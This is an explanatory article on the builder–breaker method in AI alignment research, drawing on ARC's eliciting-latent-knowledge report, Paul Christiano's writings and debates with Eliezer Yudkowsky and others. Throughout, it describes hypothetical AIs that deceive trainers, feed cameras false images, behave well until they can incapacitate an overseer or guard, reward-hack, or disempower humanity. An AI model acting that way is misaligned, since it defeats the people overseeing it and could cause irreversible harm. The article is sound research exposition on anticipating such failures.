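# The builder–breaker method of searching for worst-case counterexamples in AI alignment

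## How the builder–breaker game is played

Builder–breaker is a method for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Researchers play it on paper as a game with two roles. The builder proposes a strategy for training an AI and defends it. The breaker looks for a scenario, consistent with what people know about the world, in which that strategy produces an AI that deceives or harms people. One such scenario is enough to reject the strategy, however unlikely it may be. The argument for this strict rule is that the first serious failure with a powerful AI might leave nobody able to try again.

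In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) described his work as alternating between thinking up an alignment algorithm and thinking up a story about how it fails. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a December report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the first task to a builder and the second to a breaker, and set out the rules. One person can play both roles. The failure Christiano most wants to exclude is what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it.

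### Why training examples leave the result open

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. To train it, engineers feed it examples, measure how far its outputs are from the desired ones (the loss), and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the loss, usually by gradient descent. Engineers choose the examples and the loss, then rely on this procedure to find a function that does well on them rather than writing the function by hand.

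Many different functions can fit the same training data equally well. Suppose the training examples pair the inputs 1, 2 and 3 with the outputs 1, 2 and 3. The function f(x) = x fits them perfectly, and so does g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added term is zero at each of the three inputs. For the input 4, however, f gives 4 and g gives 10. A fourth example pairing 4 with 4 would rule out g, but other functions would still match f on all four inputs and differ from it on a fifth. Real training procedures are more likely to produce some functions than others, and researchers only partly understand which ones.

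Alignment researchers worry that two functions can look equally good on the training examples when only one does what people want. Christiano observes that most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalise to new situations and how both change as the networks grow. He would like a strategy that works however those facts turn out, which is what "worst case" means in builder–breaker.

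A strategy could meet that standard by producing an AI too weak to do harm, so the game has a second requirement. The strategy must also be competitive with the unaligned benchmark, the ordinary training method that developers would use if they gave no thought to alignment. This means it costs little more than the benchmark and performs little worse. Christiano and colleagues ask that it use only a small amount of extra computation. They fear that if a dangerous method works much better than the safe ones, someone will use it. Theory alone may not settle whether a strategy is competitive. Christiano notes that it matters a good deal whether the safe version costs 1.01 times as much as the benchmark or 101 times as much, and researchers would have to measure that.

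Christiano's example of a benchmark is an AI that watches the world through cameras and controls motors. Engineers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions, ask people to rate the predicted videos, train another model to predict the ratings, and let the AI search for plans that rate well. In the failure story, the predictive model comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Some plans gain enough influence, in ways the raters cannot see, to feed the cameras false images. These images can look better than any real future, so the search selects a plan that produces them. Christiano thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain, and perhaps only after a long time. He still rejects the method, because he finds nothing in the story that contradicts what he knows about the real world.

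### The five steps of a round

ARC wrote the game's rules for one problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to train a model to report what it knows, including things that people cannot check. The reporter is the part of the model that answers questions. Christiano and colleagues describe a round in five steps.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. For ELK this is mainly a description of how the model makes its predictions and how the people who label the training data reach their answers.
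3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible. The builder can ask the breaker for more details and look for inconsistencies among them, or argue that the strategy would produce the wanted reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument at step 5, play goes back to step 2 and the breaker looks for another counterexample. If the breaker wins, play goes back to step 1 and the builder needs a new strategy. The breaker therefore has to succeed only once to defeat a strategy, however many counterexamples the builder has already answered.

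In most rounds, the builder starts with a proposal much vaguer than an algorithm. The builder might suggest that people label only the examples they feel sure about, which covers many possible strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat them all at once. If the breaker cannot, the builder fills in details. Christiano and colleagues say this makes the breaker's job easier, because the breaker then has a definite procedure to attack. They seldom make either side's case fully precise, and they compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because she believes she could formalise it on demand. They accept that if a breaker could not turn a vague counterexample into a precise one, that would be a sign that the players had trusted their intuitions too far.

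The game succeeds if it produces either a strategy that appears to work on paper and is ready for testing in practice, or a test case that defeats every algorithm anyone can think of and weakens the belief that a solution ought to exist. Christiano also counts a general explanation of why alignment might be impossible as a victory, since it would show which extra assumptions a working approach would need. He put the chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works at 25–50%. Even then, he expected convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story, rather than a proof of safety. He expected the practical effort that followed to be orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical one.

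### What counts as a counterexample

A counterexample is a scenario, consistent with what is known, in which the proposed strategy produces a clearly bad result. The scenario need not be likely. Christiano and colleagues defend one of their own test cases because it is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible, and conclude that a strategy "is not allowed to fail" there, whatever the odds that real models work that way. The breaker also need not describe the whole world, and can leave out details that don't affect whether the strategy works, such as who is president.

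The models in these scenarios are often far simpler than real neural networks. A breaker may suppose that a model simulates physics at a low level, or that it deduces conclusions from a list of axioms. Christiano grants that networks will not learn anything so tidy, but replies that capable models will probably take some steps that resemble deduction or physical modelling, and that he knows of no alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated. He argues that a bigger and messier model is more likely to have a given good property in some part, but less likely to have it in every part. Simple models also take less work to analyse. One commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* points out that the worst case is often radically easier to think about than realistic cases, and calls it the second-simplest assumption available, after the assumption that the problem never comes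 up. The imagined model must still be capable, so Christiano dismisses a failure story that depends on the model being too weak to use language or to grasp roughly what people want.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough to go back to looking for algorithms. Christiano answered that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", and called this a low bar. The burden of proof therefore falls on the builder, who can require the breaker to add detail. This is the builder's main tool, because added detail tends to reveal when a story is incoherent.

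*My research methodology* gives an example in which this works, up to a point. The strategy under attack was imitative generalisation, which searches for a model of the world that people can understand and use to predict the data. Christiano, as breaker, imagined a model that describes everything in terms of atoms. The training data are easy to read off such a simulation. Statements linking the atoms to the things people care about would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so the search would leave them out. People would then have a perfect predictor but could not learn what they wanted to know from it. The builder could reject this story because a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a situation that includes the computer itself. Christiano then repaired the story. A model that reasons loosely about some parts of the world could still use concepts that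 are lower-level than human ones, or alien to humans, which would cause the same difficulty. He judged that this version could really happen, and went back to improving or replacing the strategy.

A breaker cannot be expected to supply every detail of a story, since nobody can specify a model with billions of parameters one number at a time. Christiano told Shah that he questions whichever parts of a story seem doubtful, but only a limited number of times before he admits that it is plausible enough. Shah replied that he did not think he could reproduce these judgments. He had also asked what stops a breaker from winning every round by answering that nobody fully controls what a model learns. Christiano wanted the breaker to be more specific and explain what kind of model the training produced, why that model did well on the training data, and how it then came to do something terrible.

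A researcher who worked on ELK concedes much the same in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, an essay that grew out of long conversations with Christiano. The researcher writes that discarding an algorithm because one can tell a plausible story about how it fails "requires a lot of judgment", and calls most of the proposals in the ARC report "potshots". These were quick attempts at the full problem, worth making because one of them might have worked and because their failures show where the difficulty lies. The researcher recommends moving as soon as possible to cases small enough to write down completely.

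For ELK, ARC replaced part of this judgment with three conditions. To win, the breaker has to argue that the model gave a bad answer despite knowing better. Christiano and colleagues divide that claim into the conditions below.

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually the question concerns something concrete that people easily understand, and the situation is a central example of the thing in question, well away from any borderline.
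- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best evidence is a model that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while reporting that the event did not happen.

In the report's running example, a vault called the SmartVault guards a diamond. A model predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond because a convincing fake will have replaced the real one. If the model answers that the diamond is still in the room, it meets all three conditions. A model that gives a debatable answer to an ambiguous question does not meet them. If the breaker could find only ambiguous cases like this against a strategy, ARC would already consider the strategy very promising.

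The restriction to clear failures also explains why Christiano thinks it is reasonable to ask for success in the worst case. He says he would first wonder why an engineer should be able to design a bridge that stands up even in the worst case. But he compares egregious misalignment to opening a malicious compressed file and finding that the computer now records every keystroke and sends it to a stranger. Well-written software should prevent that regardless of how the facts about compression turn out. He adds that few failures are so distinct from what the user wanted that one can hope to avoid them in every case. Some readers objected that strong optimisation produces egregious misalignment by default. He agreed that it is in some sense the default without extensive countermeasures, but held that it was still avoidable.

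### How strict the standard is

A commenter on *My research methodology* tried to place the method on a five-grade scale of what it takes to convince a researcher that an alignment scheme is good enough.

| Grade | What satisfies the researcher |
|---|---|
| Naive alignment | A story about how the scheme works |
| Typical-case alignment | After a hard search for ways to fail, failure does not seem the most likely outcome |
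| Worst-case alignment | After a hard search, no plausible failure comes to mind |
| Ordinary paranoia | After a hard search, no logically and physically possible failure comes to mind |
| Security mindset | As for ordinary paranoia, plus a written argument that the scheme will not fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely true |

The commenter expected many AI companies to stop at naive alignment and the better ones to reach typical-case alignment. The commenter placed Christiano at worst-case alignment and guessed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another alignment organisation, asks for security mindset. The commenter also noted that the placement depends on what counts as "plausible". Worst-case alignment becomes ordinary paranoia if the breaker may call almost anything plausible, and typical-case alignment if the breaker must keep to likely events.

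Christiano replied that he does not regard worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia as very different. Plausibility comes in degrees, and he sees no need for a firm line as long as the most plausible remaining failure becomes less and less plausible as the work goes on. He described security mindset as a later stopping point in the same process. Once people have tried for a while to find a failure story, they can begin to ask why such stories seem impossible and try to write that down as an argument, though he expects to rely more on experiments by that stage. The ARC report already uses the language of ordinary paranoia when it appeals to what is logically and physically possible. The exact position of the line does not matter as long as every known strategy fails in some story that most researchers find credible, but it will matter once a strategy fails only in stories that half of them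 find absurd.

### Relatives in security and computer science

Builder–breaker resembles red-teaming, in which people search for inputs that make a finished AI system misbehave. A red team can check whether an attack works by trying it on the system, but in builder–breaker nobody has trained a model yet. The breaker chooses both how the future model works internally and what situation it faces, and the players settle the outcome by argument. Christiano would also want people to attack real systems later, before anyone used an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic.

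Theoretical computer science is a closer analogue, since its practitioners routinely judge an algorithm by its worst-case input. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* gives the simple example of looking for an algorithm that sorts n items using fewer than 2n log₂ n comparisons. For the list [4, 2, 1, 3], the limit is 2 × 4 × 2 = 16. Anyone can run the algorithm on that list and count the comparisons. If the count reaches 16, the algorithm has failed, and there is no need to argue about whether the counterexample is plausible.

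A theorist can specify every vertex and edge of a graph that slows an algorithm down, but nobody can fully specify a story about the world. Christiano calls this a real and big divergence from his own method, and expects it to make traditional theorists harder to win over. He concedes that it gives theorists a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case. In practice, he thinks, the difference is mostly one of degree, because theorists also start from a rough idea, such as a graph made of two dense clusters with two edges between them, and rarely need to draw the whole graph to see what the algorithm will do. That seems right about how theorists work from day to day, but when they disagree, they can always specify the full graph. Two alignment researchers who disagree about a story have nothing equivalent.

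Christiano cites the beginning of modern cryptography as a precedent. By his account, cryptographers at first reasoned with stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned these into definitions such as semantic security. That definition requires, roughly, that an eavesdropper who sees an encrypted message can work out nothing about its content that she could not have worked out without it. The researchers who developed zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, also relied on intuitive notions of "cheating" and "learning" before they had formal ones. Most of theoretical computer science passes through this informal stage quickly, which Christiano attributes partly to the field's preference for problems that are easy to formalise. He adds that the informal stage in alignment may not have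 lasted unusually long, given how few people work on the problem in his way.

One reader drew the opposite lesson from cryptography and asked why the comparison did not make Christiano more pessimistic. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe the attacks a security proof fails to cover, and that the failures he knew of in practical systems were well within what he had seen paranoid theorists worry about. He said that concrete cases of experts going wrong in subtle and surprising ways might change his mind.

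Other readers found precedents for alternating between building and breaking. One quoted Nancy Lynch, a distributed computing researcher, on how she and her colleagues approached impossibility results. They would try to prove a task impossible until they got stuck, then try to find an algorithm for it until they got stuck again, and repeat. Lynch warned against working only on the impossibility proof, because the task might turn out to be possible. Christiano's two kinds of victory correspond to the two results Lynch looked for.

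Another reader pointed to techniques in programming-language research that use counterexamples to guide a search. The builder wants to establish that "there is a strategy s such that, for every plausible world w, s is safe in w". Checking all worlds at once is hopeless, so the players keep a short list of worlds in which earlier strategies failed. The builder looks for a strategy that is safe in every world on the list, the breaker looks for a world in which that strategy fails, and each new failure joins the list. Each player then faces a much easier question than the original one, and new strategies still have to handle the old counterexamples. In programming, a computer can sometimes confirm that no further counterexample exists. In alignment, the breaker is a person with a limited imagination, so a strategy can survive either because it is safe or because nobody has thought of a world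 where it fails. When a reader raised this distinction, Christiano replied that it would become important only once someone had a strategy for which nobody could think of a failure story, and that this felt a long way off.

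## Why a single failing scenario is enough to reject a strategy

When someone describes circumstances in which a design would fail, engineers usually estimate how likely those circumstances are, build the design, and repair what breaks. Builder–breaker skips the estimate and rejects the strategy. The main defence of this rule is that with a powerful AI there may be no opportunity for repairs. The argument has five steps.

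1. Some failures of a powerful AI are irreversible.
2. A strategy that works for AI at about the human level may break soon afterwards.
3. Clear warning that it is about to break may come late.
4. People therefore have to judge the strategy before they have the evidence that would refute it.
5. Any consistent scenario in which the strategy fails is therefore enough to reject it.

Christiano and colleagues argue in the ELK report that strategies may break quickly and with little warning. The best-known argument about irreversible failure is in *AGI Ruin*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The first four steps hold up fairly well, though some only in a weaker form. The fifth follows from them only with further assumptions.

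### Failures that nobody can undo

Yudkowsky holds that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI so capable that it would kill everyone if it were unaligned. His examples include a system that can design molecular machinery and pay an unwitting person to mix the ingredients, and one that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He grants that researchers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems first, but if the critical try fails, no one will be alive to learn from the mistake.

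Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks that if people could go back four years after every catastrophe and try again, they would learn within a century which ideas work. He also thinks a cautious developer cannot simply wait, because he estimates that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be too.

Yudkowsky restated the point in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, which describes a gap between Before and After. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that people can observe their failures and learn from them before the gap, but after it "failure kills the observer". The commenter adds that AI may cross the gap gradually, but that lessons learned before it would still have to hold afterward.

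Christiano accepts much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky's list, he writes that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. But he disagrees that a single failure would rapidly lead to doom. He expects that before any AI can overpower people with molecular machinery, slightly weaker systems will have either killed people in more boring ways or greatly advanced human research. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities for long, since gradient descent selects for systems that do impressive things.

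If these objections are right, the critical try comes at a different time and looks different, but it still comes. A reviewer for Lawfare goes further and lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The answer matters a great deal for estimating the chance of extinction, but the first step of the argument requires only that an AI could succeed.

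### How quickly a strategy could break

People can keep an AI in line by checking its plans only as long as they can follow those plans. Christiano and colleagues fear that any method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people may fail very quickly once AI becomes superhuman in a few important areas, leaving no time to develop a replacement. The faster AI improves, the worse this problem gets. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said his expectations were anchored to a takeoff of one to two years, because AI systems take roughly that long to become a couple of times better.

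Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that moving from a lower level of intelligence to a much higher one drastically changes an AI's operating conditions, because it gives the AI options it did not have before. New problems may then appear, and problems that developers had patched may return.

Christiano replies that no foreseeable way of building AI requires such a leap. Developers will keep training their systems as they gradually become more capable, so the strategy can be adjusted along the way. He calls Yudkowsky's contrary view "clearly overconfident". If he is right, each new system resembles the one before it, and a strategy that worked last month is probably still close to working. But developers can only adjust a strategy if they notice it has started to fail, so gradual progress helps much less if failures are hard to see.

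### How late the warning could come

Yudkowsky's main example of a hidden failure is an AI that behaves well to deceive its trainers. He supposes that this problem appears about as early as the average alignment problem of superintelligence, so around half of the others would first arise in systems that were already deceptive. Researchers could try to provoke these later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all of the dangerous ones, reproduce each in the right form, and find solutions that carry over to much more capable systems.

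Christiano finds this misleading. He says that researchers can study deception in advance, and that the order in which problems appear makes little difference to the overall odds. If people fail to solve deception, they die regardless of the other problems, but if they solve it, they can observe those problems and work on them.

He argued about the same question in December 2022 with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, another alignment organisation. Alfour thought that researchers get poor feedback on alignment because people are bad at breaking its abstract central concepts into parts they can measure. So he expected researchers to miss sudden changes in how an AI stores and uses information. For instance, an AI connected to the internet might start keeping notes there, and researchers who had learned to read its internal numbers would be looking in the wrong place.

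Christiano asked why such a change would coincide with a catastrophe. He argued that networks constantly change how they represent information, so researchers ought to have many earlier cases to study. If Alfour meant a one-time change, he needed to explain why and when it would happen. Christiano was almost certain that researchers could study reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, in the laboratory and measure whether a remedy worked. He was less sure about an AI that behaves well only until it can safely misbehave. If that problem arises at all, he put the chance of being able to study it in advance at somewhat over 50%.

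Christiano also described a laboratory result that he thought would alarm the large AI companies. In this result, an overseer catches and corrects an AI that tries to cheat. A more capable version behaves well until it can incapacitate the overseer, and then does so without any failed attempts first. Alfour doubted that misbehaviour in a laboratory would persuade anyone, and expected an AI in the real world to wait until it could win. Christiano conceded that the warning might cause only a short delay if the problem proved hard to fix, and that a remedy might work up to the human level and then fail. He guessed that developers would slow down for three to six months if the risk looked significant but subtle, and for one to two years in a typical bad case.

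So the two men disagreed less about whether a warning would come than about whether anyone would act on it. Christiano also doubts that people would, and a warning they ignore helps them little more than one that comes late. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he writes that developers can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they won't be forced to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but doesn't much affect the scientific one. He told Filan that the response to COVID-19 had been about as bad as the worst quarter of the outcomes he had considered. He thinks that response should also settle his argument with people who dismiss such worries by asking why anyone in the future wouldn't "just" take some obvious precaution.

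### Judging without the decisive evidence

If a strategy may break suddenly, without a warning that anyone heeds, people have to decide whether to trust it before they have seen it fail. This worried Yudkowsky long before he wrote *AGI Ruin*. When someone suggested to him in 2016 that it was an empirical question which alignment problems would turn out to be hard, he answered that he was nervous about whether anyone could test the disagreement "before the mission-critical stage" (Yudkowsky, 2016).

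Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano agrees with the first claim and rejects the second. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, standards they cannot yet meet for understanding networks, and theoretical questions they cannot yet answer, and he expects a lot of useful feedback from these. Yudkowsky says outright that weaker systems can provide information, so the disagreement is about how much of it will still apply to stronger ones.

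Some critics see a flaw in any argument of this kind. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in an essay that Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not offer "a testable theory that can be falsified with data" (quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*). The complaint has some force, because if only a catastrophe could settle the matter, a pessimist never has to give up a prediction. But an optimist has the same problem, since years of good behaviour from weaker systems would not prove that a strategy works for stronger ones.

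People will have to make decisions with partial evidence, some of it good, so theoretical arguments should be taken seriously. Christiano expects that for some of the largest questions in alignment, people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning instead of feedback from experience.

### From one attempt to every scenario

Even if all of this is right, it does not follow that one failing scenario is enough to reject a strategy. A skydiver needs her parachute to open the first time, but she does not need one that would open in every conceivable circumstance. Having only one attempt makes failure worse and removes the chance to correct it, but it does not make an unlikely scenario more likely.

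Researchers using builder–breaker may reject the strategy that is more likely to work. Suppose they understand strategy A thoroughly and know that it fails in exactly one scenario, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. They know of no scenario in which strategy B fails, but they have examined it less closely and judge that there is a 1 in 10 chance they have missed something fatal. Someone with a single attempt should choose A, which has a 99.9% chance of working, over B, which has a 90% chance. Under builder–breaker, researchers reject A and keep B unless a breaker finds a scenario in which it fails.

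Yudkowsky does not draw the strict conclusion either. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin* he says he is not asking for proof or absolute certainty. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out some enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks anyone who got that far could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort. He is pessimistic because he thinks people are nowhere near even this standard, so his version of the first-try argument does not depend on ruling out every failure.

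Even a single attempt at building an AI may run into the worst case, because the AI will make so many decisions. Christiano asked Filan to imagine a system that appears to work well, but that in one out of every quadrillion decisions concludes that it is time to start killing all the humans. Testers who checked a trillion of its decisions would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing this happen. If copies of the system then made ten quadrillion decisions in use, it would happen about ten times. Because one bad decision can do unlimited harm, good average behavior is not enough, and it is reasonable to demand that a finished AI behave acceptably in every situation it might meet.

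Builder–breaker is more demanding because the breaker also chooses what kind of AI comes out of training, and developers train a given system only once or a few times. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, by alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris, distinguishes this situation from one in which an AI is searching for ways to cause harm. If ten clever people check an unaligned AI's proposals for hidden traps, the AI will probably find a trap they miss, even if harmful proposals are rare, because it is looking for them. By contrast, gradient descent does not search for models that will kill people, so if training could produce dangerous models, Shlegeris writes, "what matters is how common they are, not whether they exist at all". If half of the models that training might find were aligned, people would have a 50% chance of surviving. Shlegeris admits that he confused the two situations until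 shortly before he wrote the essay.

This is a serious problem for the fifth step. A breaker wins a round by describing a bad model that training could produce. By Shlegeris's reasoning, this shows that the danger exists but not how large it is.

A defender of the rule could answer that nobody knows how common the bad models are. Christiano says that questions about how networks behave outside their training conditions are subtle, and that for now researchers mostly don't know the answers. A breaker's scenario might have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2, and a builder who dismisses it as unlikely is guessing. This uncertainty is a good reason not to trust a strategy while the scenario remains unanswered, but a weaker reason to abandon the strategy, since further study might show that the scenario is rare.

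I think a single failing scenario is enough because rejecting a strategy on paper does little harm. Christiano just looks for a better one, and nobody has to switch off a working system. He told Filan that he is "pretty lax about the plausibility of the doom stories" at this stage of the work, since even a wild case can show him what an algorithm has to handle. Researchers can use this rule to decide when to keep searching, but they would need a different rule, one that accounts for probabilities, to decide whether to use an AI.

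### Improvising until the situation changes

Christiano does not think that survival depends on finding a worst-case solution. In the comments on *My research methodology*, he told a critic that they disagreed about the odds mainly because he thought it "much, much more likely" that "winging it" would work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. He was comparing his view with a very pessimistic one, so this does not mean he expected improvising to succeed. But he gave improvising more weight than his hopes for new alignment technology, which he thought might remove 25–50% of the total risk.

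In his reply to Yudkowsky, he says he expects AI systems to become useful for suggesting ideas, finding faults in them and proposing repairs well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He acknowledges Yudkowsky's objection that if people cannot solve alignment, it is not obvious why AI systems would, but he argues that faster research brings the solution sooner as well as the danger.

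Although his research focuses on cases where almost everything goes wrong, Christiano writes that "you can get a lot of survival probability from easier worlds". He also warns against betting on one particular piece of luck, because even if alignment turns out to be easy, people would probably guess wrongly about what makes it easy. He thinks that no existing plan is particularly likely to work without a lot of revision, but that if the problem is severe and emerges quickly, people would be much better off starting from a plan that looks as if it could work on paper.

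### Other grounds for assuming the worst

Shlegeris wrote his essay because he thought people were mixing up several arguments for worst-case assumptions. These arguments call for different replies to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

| Ground for assuming the worst | Reply to "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| An opponent is searching for the failure | An opponent will find odd actions that chance would not |
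| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | The scenario is typical, and we should argue about the proportions |
| A solution to the hard case also covers the easier ones | Perhaps, but let us try to solve it anyway |
| Extra work does the most good in worlds that are worse than expected | Agreed, but this is where effort counts |
| Many unlikely failures add up | Agreed, but it is worth preventing each of them |

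He adds Ryan Greenblatt's point that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans. Mary Phuong suggests sorting the arguments by whether they concern what will happen or where to direct effort. Only an argument about what will happen gives a reason to expect disaster.

Builder–breaker fits best with the argument that a strategy that handles the worst case will also handle easier ones. A cryptographer assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though she doesn't believe this is usually true, because a scheme that survives the assumption will also work when nobody is listening. If she can't find such a scheme, she learns that people must protect the channel in some other way. Shlegeris thinks the demand for competitive strategies often has a similar motive. Researchers who make this demand don't necessarily expect developers to fail to coordinate at all, but a strategy that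 works without coordination will also work with it. The argument fails if the pessimistic assumption makes the problem impossible, because researchers may then miss a solution to the problem they actually face.

The argument about where effort counts gives less support than it may seem to. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, p, is a logistic function of how far alignment research has advanced beyond the difficulty of the problem:

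p = 1 / (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty))

The benefit of a little more progress is then p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This equals 0.25 when p is 50%, and 0.0099, about 25 times less, when p is 1% or 99%. Someone who expects alignment to go well should therefore concentrate on worlds somewhat worse than expected, and someone who expects it to go badly should concentrate on better ones. Under this formula, neither should concentrate on the very worst world, where extra work achieves almost nothing.

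Shlegeris's example of an unlikely failure is a terrorist who joins the people labelling the training data and poisons it. He does not expect this to happen, but he thinks there may be a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 1% chance, independently of the others, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Failure stories are therefore worth collecting even when no single one is very worrying, provided there are many of them.

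### Why the worst case may be easier to study

Christiano gives another reason for the rule, which is not on Shlegeris's list. He admits that a strategy that works in the worst case may not exist. If one does, he thinks it could be easier to find than one that only works in practice, because it is usually easier to think of one story about how an algorithm fails than to describe how it will behave. A breaker may be able to reject several proposals, each with a short argument, in the time it takes an experimenter to train a model and get results. An algorithm that works in the worst case would also have to work in very simple or extreme cases, so researchers can spend much of their time on those, and they can start before anyone knows what future AI will look like.

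He told Filan that he strips each failure story down to the fewest parts that still lead to doom, then tries to design an algorithm for that case alone. If he succeeds, he looks for one algorithm that handles all the cases so far. He had spent the previous three months on one case, in which a model thinks in concepts unlike human ones. Arguing on paper seems to save time mainly in rejecting strategies, and finding a good replacement can still take months.

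The strict rule also prevents researchers from cheating by accident, which is easy to do when they make a hard problem manageable by assuming part of it away. Christiano prefers assumptions about the outside world, such as that no single decision can do catastrophic damage. He is wary of assumptions about the algorithm itself, such as that an AI will adopt whatever objective its designers used in training. He compares this to helping oneself to a "magical ingredient". Researchers who then try to solve the rest of the problem will tend to favour solutions that rely mostly on that ingredient. In builder–breaker, the breaker can counter such a solution by describing an AI that learned some other objective.

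Christiano thinks worst-case alignment resembles a problem in mathematics or theoretical computer science, while real-world alignment is a messy practical problem. In those fields, he says, people can surprisingly often either solve a problem or understand clearly why they cannot. He allows that worst-case alignment might be an exception, as hard as the unsolved question of whether P equals NP. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, so he wanted experiments to continue alongside the theory. Experiments can also reveal facts that theorists had not thought to ask about, including some that make alignment easier.

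## The SmartVault: four ways of training an honest reporter

In the ELK report, the builder proposes four ways of training an AI to answer questions honestly, and the breaker defeats each of them. Christiano and colleagues set all four rounds in an imaginary building called the SmartVault, whose owner wants to protect a diamond from thieves. The building has a camera and many sensors and mechanical devices. Together these can stop even very sophisticated thieves, but the owner doesn't know how to operate them all, so an AI does it.

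### What the camera leaves out

This AI works like Christiano's example of a benchmark. A model called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out a given sequence of actions, and the AI searches for a sequence whose predicted video would look good to people.

People can fully understand some sequences, such as one that only locks a door, but for the rest they have to rely on the video. A complicated sequence might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The video would still look fine, so the search could select that sequence.

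The owner could install more cameras, perhaps pointing at one another, or send a guard to look. Christiano and colleagues think these precautions are sensible but do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might get around all the cameras, or incapacitate the guard and write the guard's report itself. They also dislike the idea of people having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

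ARC would rather get the missing information from the predictor. Suppose a thief is going to cover the camera with a picture of the diamond. To predict correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor has to represent that picture somewhere in its calculations. ARC calls this latent knowledge. Engineers try to extract it by adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answers that the diamond is gone, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

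### Two Bayes nets

To find out whether training would produce an honest reporter, the breaker has to specify how the predictor works. In ARC's test case, both the predictor and the people who label the training data reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of what depends on what. Each node stands for something that could turn out in different ways, such as whether a thief has taken the diamond. An arrow from that node to "the camera shows a diamond" means that the picture depends on whether the theft happened. The net also includes the probability of each outcome, given the nodes that point to it.

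Anyone who learns the value of one node can use these numbers to update the probabilities of the others, a process statisticians call inference. Reasoning from causes to effects is easy, but reasoning from an effect back to its causes can be extremely hard because many combinations of causes might explain what the camera shows.

In an example with invented numbers, the people watching the vault think there is a 10% chance that a thief has taken the diamond and an independent 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has put a fake picture in front of the camera. They now see a diamond on the video. Either the diamond is still there (probability 0.9), or a thief took it and the picture is fake (probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001). They should therefore put the chance of a theft at 0.0001 ÷ 0.9001, or about 1 in 9,000.

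The predictor predicts the same video as the people do, but it can also calculate what the vault's actions will do. Suppose those actions make the fake picture certain and the theft 99% likely. The fake picture looks the same whether or not the diamond is behind it, so the video gives no reason to lower the 99%. The predictor therefore puts the probability of theft at 99%, while the people believe the diamond is safe.

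### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce. They want the direct translator, which converts the values of the nodes in the predictor's net into values for the nodes in the human net. For instance, the predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human net has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is, picks the human description that fits them, and answers accordingly. In the illustration above, its answer is that the diamond is almost certainly gone.

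The human simulator uses much less of what the predictor has worked out. It takes only the video and the list of actions, and calculates what a person would conclude from them. Its answer is that the diamond is almost certainly safe, because a person would believe that.

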